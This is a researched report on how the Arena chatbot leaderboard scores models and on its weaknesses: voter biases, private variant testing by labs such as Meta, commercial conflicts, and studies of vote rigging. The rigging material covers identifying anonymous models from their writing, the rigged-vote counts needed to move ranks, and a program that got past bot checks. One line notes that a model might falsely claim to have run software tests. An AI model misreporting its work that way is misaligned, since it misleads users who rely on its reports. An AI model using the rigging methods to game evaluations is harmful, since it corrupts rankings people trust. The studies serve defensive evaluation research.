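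If style control removed only bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that have right answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this on 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs and Zilinskas works on. They adjusted for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 11% higher odds of winning for bold text and 17% for varied vocabulary.

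Correcting for formatting alone dropped Mistral Large from third place to 24th, and the full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better, and they recommend publishing both. A claim that a model is among the best is better supported if it holds in both rankings. If it holds in only one, the model's position depends on how much the reader cares about presentation.

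Presentation does not explain most of the voting. Even the full fit, which included all the features and the identity of both models, matched only 64% of the votes used to estimate it.

### Two biases in votes from direct chats

When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, in May 2026, it found two new biases in those votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

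The first bias does little harm to any particular model if each appears equally often on both sides, but it blurs the differences between models because some votes depend on position and not on the answer. The second bias can help one company at the expense of another. Users choose the model in a direct chat, so a company with many regular users would supply the earlier turns more often and so gain an advantage in many of the battles that follow.

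Data from 2025 suggests that earlier turns in a conversation affect how well models do. When a user continued a conversation after voting, the next two models received the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, but the decline was much smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Models may do better when continuing text that resembles their own, or users may dislike an abrupt change of style, but the data does not show which.

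Arena dealt with both biases as it deals with style, by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry fit for the text, vision, search and document boards. The first term marks battles that came from direct chats and captures the advantage of the left-hand side. The second marks a model from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates both advantages from the votes and keeps them out of the scores. Arena did not give the size of either advantage in its announcement.

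### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking results. Arena draws a random sample of battles, breaks each answer into individual claims, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep "The current US president is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job". AI agents with web search then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates with a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

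The answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins a "factuality battle". If answer A makes ten claims that average 90% and answer B makes two that average 98%, B wins, even if A was much more helpful. A wider gap counts as a stronger win. When only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie if those claims are mostly true, and that answer loses if they are mostly false. An answer with no checkable claims therefore can't lose.

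Arena counters the incentive to say nothing by fitting one set of scores to both votes and factuality results, weighted 75% and 25%. If there are only two models, and the first gets 60% of the votes but 45% of the factuality result, its combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 45%, or about 56%. Its lead falls from 70 points on votes alone to 44.

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles, and over 700,000 from search battles. About 87% of the text claims were true. Among professional fields, law and government had the least accurate answers.

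OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level as Arena gave more weight to factuality. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also fell, though Mistral Medium 3.5 did not. How far a model falls depends on the weight. Arena set it at 25% as a compromise, and readers cannot change it on the leaderboard.

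Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between vote scores and fact-checking scores, so a high Arena score is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right. This is the broadest evidence so far on how closely votes track correctness, and it agrees with the smaller studies.

The factuality score also has limits. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as very pedantic, which may not suit users' needs. The checking also misses false statements about the conversation itself. For example, a web search can't reveal that a model falsely claimed to have run a set of software tests.

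### Who votes, and on what

By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes across all its services. The voters are unpaid volunteers. LMArena considers this a strength because people who vote out of interest have no quota to rush through. Relying on volunteers also means nobody selects voters to represent the public or a particular business's customers.

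Scale AI has published more detail about the users of its own arena, who have to register and verify their identity. In September 2025 their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Arena's users may differ, but both sites attract people who already like using chatbots.

Arena and Scale AI's arena receive different kinds of prompts. In a release of Arena data from April to July 2025, 26% of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. On Scale AI's arena, only 12% involved coding, and most were ordinary questions and conversation. GPT-5 Chat led that leaderboard in September 2025, and models with extended reasoning often ranked below versions of the same model without it. Reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but too few prompts were difficult for this to affect the overall result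 much.

People's standards may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this with Arena votes on fixed versions of models. Because these models don't change, any decline in their results must come from the prompts, the opponents or the voters.

### Boards for experts and occupations

Votes on greetings or requests for short poems are weak evidence of which of two leading models is more capable. Arena has long had a Hard category for more demanding prompts, but it includes about a third of all prompts. An AI model sorts the prompts, with mixed results. LMArena found that the classifier it was using in 2025 identified only 60% of the prompts that four larger models labeled as hard.

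In November 2025, Arena introduced the Expert board, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts with the deepest reasoning and the most specific requests. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the scores of 139 models on this board and the general one, with style control applied to both.

| Model (1 December 2025) | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
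| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |

On general prompts the two models were practically tied. On expert prompts Claude Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, which means an expected win rate of about 65%. Models that reason before they answer typically scored 15 points higher on the Expert board than on the general one, while other models typically scored 9 points lower. Opus 4.5 was one exception, since it gained more without extended reasoning (85 points) than with it (52).

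The comparison is good evidence that the general board can hide large differences, but LMArena chose this pair as an illustration, so the gap is not typical. A board with 5.5% of the votes also has margins of error about four times as wide as the general board's. Arena selects prompts by their content and doesn't check voters' qualifications. Someone who can write a detailed question about contract law may be unable to spot a mistake in the answer.

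Arena launched eight occupational boards at the same time, covering software and IT; writing and language; science; entertainment, sports and media; business and finance; mathematics; law and government; and medicine. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) supports dividing votes this way. It analyzed more than 100,000 battles on Scale AI's arena and found that a user's profession strongly affected both what they asked and which models they preferred. People in science and engineering mostly wanted problems solved, while lawyers often wanted help with drafting. But a narrower board does not always separate the leading models more clearly. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead was smaller on the software board than on the full one.

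## Private testing, selected variants and who pays Arena

Private variants are unreleased models that Arena hosts under code names. They let a developer see how voters react before it decides what to release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, first appeared on the site as "nano-banana". By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

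Private testing gives developers the opinions of thousands of people outside the company. It also lets them try many variants and publish only the best score, or advertise a score from a variant that customers never receive.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised an Arena score of 1417. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released.

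Many users noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. *Llama 4*, in the newsletter Interconnects, attributed the difference to the phrase in the announcement and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In its statement, as copied by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. LMArena also promised to tighten its rules and test the version that people could download.

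By 12 April the public Maverick ranked 32nd, behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. Despite the 30-place drop, The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between scores were often marginal and that the ranking had its own oddities, with the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks the public model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release (*Llama 4 Maverick*). That is a respectable rank, but well below the second place that Meta had advertised.

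### How many variants companies tested

Meta had tested far more than one variant. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. LMArena removed private battles from the datasets it published, so most of this data could not reveal private variants. The researchers therefore collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They acknowledge that this method can misattribute some models.

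They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that work with images, for a total of 43. The three months included the run-up to Llama 4, so the count probably reflects Meta's busiest period of testing and may miss tests other companies ran at other times.

Circumstantial evidence also suggests that the practice was older. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead on 21 November. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly lead twice in one week with different models unless it had been testing several at once.

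Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of these companies, and they explain that the study grew out of Cohere's experience on the site. In November 2024, Cohere complained to the site's organisers that its model Aya Expanse was getting too few battles, and learned in the discussions that some competitors were testing several variants privately.

In its reply, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism but did not dispute the count of 27. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

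The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMArena pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to say explicitly in a future version that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear. An academic lab could have read them without realising that it could enter ten versions of the same model.

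### What luck is worth

Singh and colleagues' main statistical argument is that publishing the best of many results raises a score even if all the variants are equally good.

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes. The copies have the same true strength, but some will happen to get easier prompts or more sympathetic voters. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a model that wins about half its battles, and leaving out ties, it is roughly:

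standard error = 695 × √(0.25 / number of votes)

The 695 converts win rates into Arena points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points.

A single copy is as likely to score too high as too low, so its expected error is zero. But if the errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 copies will score on average 2.0 standard errors too high, or about 13 points. With 50 copies, the average is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points.

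| Identical variants tested | Expected best, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 7 |

The first few extra variants help most. Going from one variant to ten adds 10 points at 3,000 votes each, while going from ten to fifty adds only about 4 more.

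LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, slightly less than the 14 in the table. Ties could explain most of the difference because they make results vary less. If a third of the battles were ties, the standard error would fall to about 5.2 points and the expected gain to about 12.

An advantage of 11 to 14 points cannot make a mediocre model a leader, but it matters at the top of the text board, where only 18 points separated the first twelve models in early September 2026.

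Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their two figures contradict each other. In the second version of their paper, they say in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. More variants should raise the best score further, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation. By the multipliers above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27.

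LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily and that this choice, not anything about Arena itself, determined the figure of 100. The objection is sound, because the simulation shows that choosing the best variant raises the score but cannot show by how much on the real site.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence that the copies differed.

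Singh and colleagues argued that a developer could publish the 1069 and say nothing about the 1052, not that the copies differed. Still, the 17-point gap is unremarkable, because each score had a margin of roughly ±21 points, and with margins that wide, two identical copies will differ by about 12 points on average. The experiment confirms that scores vary by chance, which was already clear from the published intervals, but two copies are too few to measure how much a company could gain by testing 27.

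New votes gradually remove this kind of advantage. Suppose the luckiest of the 27 copies has 3,000 votes and a score 13 points too high. Its earlier luck doesn't affect the next 3,000 votes, so they are right on average and reduce the excess in the combined score to about 6 points. After 27,000 new votes, the excess is about one point. If Arena discards the old votes, the excess disappears at once. LMArena is therefore right that the bias shrinks towards zero, but companies usually announce the score from launch day, when the bias is largest.

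### Gains that new votes do not remove

Real variants are rarely identical. Late in development, a company often has several candidates that differ in their final training and do well on different tests. If voters really prefer one of them, it will keep its lead however many new votes are added.

Singh and colleagues tested this with two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to be final candidates. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than two standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it, but the margins of error are too wide to tell how large the true difference was.

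Real differences between variants can matter more than luck. If the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, roughly three times the gain from luck with 3,000 votes each. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger competitor because it could choose among several variants, while the competitor entered only one.

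LMArena regards this kind of gain as legitimate. It wrote that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable if voters' preferences are what the developer and its customers care about. But the "best" variant here is the one that wins the most votes, and voters also reward length, formatting and cheerfulness. Meta customised the experimental Maverick for human preference, so new votes would probably have confirmed that people liked it. They could not have shown whether it was more accurate, better at programming or the same model Meta had released.

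### Who gets the prompts and votes

Private tests also give developers data. When a company runs its own model for Arena, every prompt in that model's battles passes through the company's servers. Using battle counts, Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers usually have to rely on public data releases or ask for a 20% sample of their own models' battles.

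A provider with more variants on Arena collects more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

LMArena accused the paper of undercounting open models, saying it put their share at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for "fully open-source" models and another 29.7% for "open-weight" models, a category that includes Meta's Llama. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's total. By either count, proprietary models have about 60% of the data.

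This data could help a company prepare for later votes, because users repeat some prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word among those it received in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A company could train on such prompts directly, use them to write similar ones, or learn which subjects to give more weight in training.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with the same training budget but different shares of data from Arena battles. The rest of the data came from Cohere's own collection of exercises in mathematics, code, languages and following instructions. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

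| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" improvement in the paper's summary. LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard in place of Arena because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings.

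A high correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. The training may also have taught it habits that GPT-4o rates highly. The change in win rate is equivalent to about 200 points on Arena's scale, but the experiment gives no good reason to expect a gain that large in a real ranking. Training on Arena's prompts probably still helps to some extent.

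The paper also concludes from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. This evidence is weaker, because training on conversations would probably not raise a multiple-choice score much, even if it made a model more useful in conversation generally. A test on open-ended prompts from another site would have been more informative.

### The rules now and the paper's five demands

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which differ for anonymous tests and public early releases. In an anonymous test, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a variant, shares the result privately with the developer and removes the variant from the site. The developer can withdraw the variant before the test ends. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete.

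A developer that wants a public score before general release must also put the model in Arena's direct chat under its own name and publicly promise to release it everywhere within two weeks. It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

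These conditions directly address the Maverick problem but do less about the choice among variants, the main concern of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper made five demands.

| Demand | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently, with no retraction | Not adopted. Developers receive the results of anonymous tests privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
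| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, has a newer version, or has cheaper and better competitors |
| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Not adopted as a rule. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every model removed from battles | Adopted. A public list records all retired models |

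Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps the label until the model has enough new votes, though the rule gives no number. In its 2025 reply to the paper, LMArena had planned to apply the label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep it until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the old votes stayed in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would reduce the 13-point excess in the example to about 8.

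Readers can learn from the label that a score may change, but not how many variants the developer tried. That number matters because a score of 1500 is better evidence if the developer tested one variant than if it tested 50. Singh and colleagues had asked for the number too. Publishing it would disclose less than publishing every score, but would still let readers estimate how much luck could have contributed to a launch-day score.

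Arena still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so private variants could in principle take part in up to 80%.

### Who pays Arena

Arena launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, and the customers include companies that Arena ranks. They get detailed analyses based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times, according to LMArena's announcement. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, reports in its profile of Arena that developers can use the service to test versions of a model before release. Prices depend on the number of battles, votes and prompts.

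Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that the company had passed $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year. The figure had more than tripled since December. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that this income depends on use rather than recurring subscriptions. Sales could therefore fall if developers released fewer models or did more testing in-house. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few large customers, especially leading AI labs.

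Investors have supplied a further $450 million. LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena has a conflict of interest because its rankings can help or hurt the companies that pay it, and losing one large customer could be expensive. Sacra warns that even the perception of commercial influence on the rankings could damage public trust, but gives no example of a payment changing a model's rank. It also points out that Arena has a strong reason not to sell places in the rankings, because developers would have little use for its evaluations if they thought it did.

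That reason is much weaker for private testing. A developer would object if a competitor bought a higher score, but many developers benefit from testing variants in private. If Arena published every variant's score, it would make part of its paid service less attractive. Money cannot have been the original reason for the policy, since the tests that Singh and colleagues counted took place months before the paid service began, but money may now make the policy harder to change.

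Arena says payment does not affect its method. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models the same way, keep the leaderboard free, continue publishing important datasets and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open models. In its October 2026 funding announcement, Arena presented itself as the neutral third party the world needs to check how AI behaves in real use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the announcement in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

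Outsiders can verify some of this from the code and votes that Arena publishes, but they cannot check whether every developer gets the same access to private tests, because Arena doesn't publish how many variants each developer tested or how they scored.

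## Careless and manipulated votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, which invites people to submit as many votes as they like. Some voters click without reading, and others may want a particular model to win. A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers, and people can bet on the rankings in prediction markets.

A fairly small number of votes can affect the ranking because the leading models are so close. On 22 November 2026, seven points separated first and second place on the text board, equivalent to about one percentage point of win rate. A model that had 20,000 votes, won half its battles and trailed the leader by that much would need roughly 400 extra wins to catch up. The main obstacle is that the models are anonymous, so a dishonest voter has to work out which answer came from which model.

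### Votes cast at random

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used 55,000 public Arena votes covering 64 models to test how careless voting affects the ranking. They replaced some of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st.

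The danger to a large board is probably smaller. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of votes are random, a model that should win 60% of its battles will win 59%, and its lead will shrink from 70 points to 63. The other gaps shrink in roughly the same proportion, so with enough votes the order should hardly change. The three test models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so chance could affect their results more.

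Nobody knows how many of Arena's votes are careless, and it is hard to find out because careful voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, but they agreed little on any criterion, and sometimes less than they would have by chance. Filtering out everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore remove many careful voters too.

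### How answers give models away

Researchers at Google and several universities worked with Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to tell whether a particular model had written an answer. With well-chosen prompts, classifiers that used only word choice were more than 95% accurate for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. The length of an answer was also a useful clue.

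In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 models had written an answer. Their classifier was right about 79% of the time. On answers that three models gave through Arena itself, it was right for between 22 and 30 of every 30.

Singh and colleagues identified the makers of 64 private models by asking the models who made them, but this failed with 14 others. The method is of little use for rigging votes because Arena discards votes from those conversations.

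These methods may work less well on today's leading models. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) point out that word counts are unreliable when models write in similar styles. They trained a more elaborate detector that improved accuracy on three leading models by an average of 32% relative to earlier methods. Image leaderboards have the same weakness, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025).

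### How many votes move a rank

In the rigging studies, researchers added votes to copies of Arena's past data and recalculated the scores. None of the studies tried to change the live leaderboard. The Google and university researchers used about 1.7 million past votes and simulated an attacker who recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes needed | Battles needed |
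|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 → 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 → 1 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 → 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 2 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129 → 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to start about 65 battles for every useful vote, because any given model seldom appears. Limiting each user's activity is therefore a much better defence than the vote counts alone suggest. New models' rankings are easier to manipulate because they have few votes and Arena shows them more often.

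An attacker can also change a model's rank by voting in battles between other models, because the Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together. In the earlier example of three imaginary models, A led B by 83 points and B led C by 83. If C gets 20 extra wins over B, A's lead over B grows to about 108 points, even though A was in none of the new battles.

In an idealised test by Min and colleagues, where the attacker knew the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model by about four places on average if the attacker voted only on that model's battles, and by about ten if the attacker used every battle. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the battles. However, the targets started at around 90th place on average, and it is harder to move a model near the top.

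In a more realistic test, with imperfect identification and about 23,000 past votes, an attacker with the full voting record raised a model by an average of five places, and one with only the public scores raised it by three.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 rigged votes, which moved some models up by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places required fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. These results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

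Two other methods in the study work without breaking anonymity. One is to send many prompts of a kind that suits the target model and then vote honestly. The other is to enter copies of a model that the target beats more easily than its competitors do. Each method moved some models by up to 15 places, and combining the two raised one model by 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, a voting rule that the Bradley-Terry ranking implicitly follows. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets more points the more rivals it outranks. Adding a candidate can therefore change the order of the others. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented strategic voting and strategic nominations there.

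The number of rigged votes needed to fake a high rank grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the board. Two percent of the votes is 2,000 on a board with 100,000, but 184,000 on the November text board, which has 9.2 million. A high rank is therefore easier to fake on a small specialised board than on the main one.

### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of votes that nobody has rigged. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an early public set of 57,477 Arena votes, they needed to remove only two (0.003%) to move the lead from one version of GPT-4 to another.

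The version that gained the lead had lost those two battles to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry fit, a result affects a score in proportion to how far it differs from the prediction. If a model is expected to win 95% of its battles against an opponent, one loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as one win raises it.

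| Data | Judges | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | — | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

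MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, and expert judges compared the answers of only six models. Huang and colleagues suggest that its ranking is much more stable because the judges were experts and the questions were carefully written. The gap between the top two models may matter just as much. The basketball data contains no careless voters, yet removing 0.016% of the games also changes the leader.

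*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes in the same Arena data was also enough to change the leader. When its method removed votes instead, it needed five rather than the other study's two, so the count depends on the method. Both studies used an old sample, so neither shows how many votes would change the leader today.

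### Why the confidence interval does not cover this

Confidence intervals account only for chance differences between samples of votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, a set that random sampling would almost never leave out. When they instead removed 1% of the Arena votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The leader of every other board in the table stayed first in all 100.

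The two-vote result is weak evidence that the wrong model was in first place, because the top two were practically tied. A reader who took the intervals into account would have given their order little weight. Rankings that use the intervals are harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that, on average across several datasets, putting one model above another with no overlap between their intervals took about 13 times as many changes as swapping their scores. But on the early Arena data, Huang and colleagues could still change which models tied for first by removing 29 votes.

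Manipulation is a separate problem from carelessness because a dishonest voter does not vote at random. The confidence interval is calculated as if each vote were an independent sample of users' opinions. If someone adds a thousand votes that all favour one model, its score rises and its interval narrows because it has more votes, so the rigged score looks more certain.

### What Arena does about it

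Arena has added its defences gradually.

| Date | Measure | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Keyword filter for model and company names; statistical test for internet addresses with unusual votes | — |
| Late 2024 | Bot detection by Cloudflare and Google; daily vote limit for each internet address | — |
| 14 July 2025 | AI classifier for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity; stronger limit on repeated prompts | Under 4% and about 10% of votes removed |
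| 17 September 2025 | Filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns | No figures |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes; limits on repeated prompts extended to image generation and video | "Minimal" changes in rank |
| 10 March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos | No figures |

On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had a program send 100 prompts to Arena's live site and vote on the answers. The program got past the bot checks from both Cloudflare and Google. The researchers had it vote "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena has added several filters since then, so the same test may not work today.

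The identity filters catch people who ask a model for its name, but not people who recognise its writing. The anomalous-voter filter may be more useful because it can examine a user's whole voting record. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* tested a filter of this kind on public data. When their target model was absent from a battle, some attackers voted at random and others followed the published ranking. The filter caught the first group but not the second. Arena could catch more of the second group by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would also mislead honest readers.

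Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Under the strictest setting, their most effective attacks still raised a model six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

Filtering voters does not help when the votes are honest but the selection of prompts is skewed. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a way to counter copied models, using a version of the Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly.

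Requiring people to log in would make it harder to vote from many accounts, but might put off honest users. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced, mentioned plans for an optional login. Arena's policy of April 2026 does not discuss logins, bots or vote filters.

In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Ranks changed little after it improved its filtering a year later, which is mildly reassuring but is no evidence about rigged votes that the filters missed. In its changelog, Arena does not say how many votes the September 2025 filter removes, how often it removes honest ones, or whether any of the removed votes came from an organised campaign.

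Outsiders cannot fill these gaps from the public data. In its older policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but in the current one it promises only a fraction of its data. Without the full record, outsiders cannot check it for suspicious patterns or work out how few votes would change the current leader.

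## Scores without votes: reward models, AI judges and agent behaviour

Even honest, careful votes take days to accumulate, while readers want to check a claim on launch day. A single vote also reveals little about a long task. In Arena's Agent Mode, where a model works through a task with tools, one user spent 140 turns building a website that collects Italian sports broadcasts, and the model used its tools 448 times. A vote at the end could not have shown which of those steps went well.

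In the summer of 2026, Arena introduced two ways of scoring models with fewer votes or none. AutoEval uses a reward model to predict how people would vote. Agent Arena measures what happens while an agent works.

### AutoEval

Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026. Its reward model, which Arena trained on millions of votes, takes a prompt and one answer and gives the answer a number. Arena describes four steps for scoring a new model:

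1. Arena samples real prompts from its site, along with answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the two in each pair.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on other models and calculates the score with its usual Bradley-Terry fit.

The vote in the third step is a probability:

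P(new answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of other answer − score of new answer))

If the new answer scores 1.8 and the other scores 1.3, the new answer has a 62% probability of winning. The new model then gets 0.62 of a win, whereas a human vote would give it a whole win or none. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

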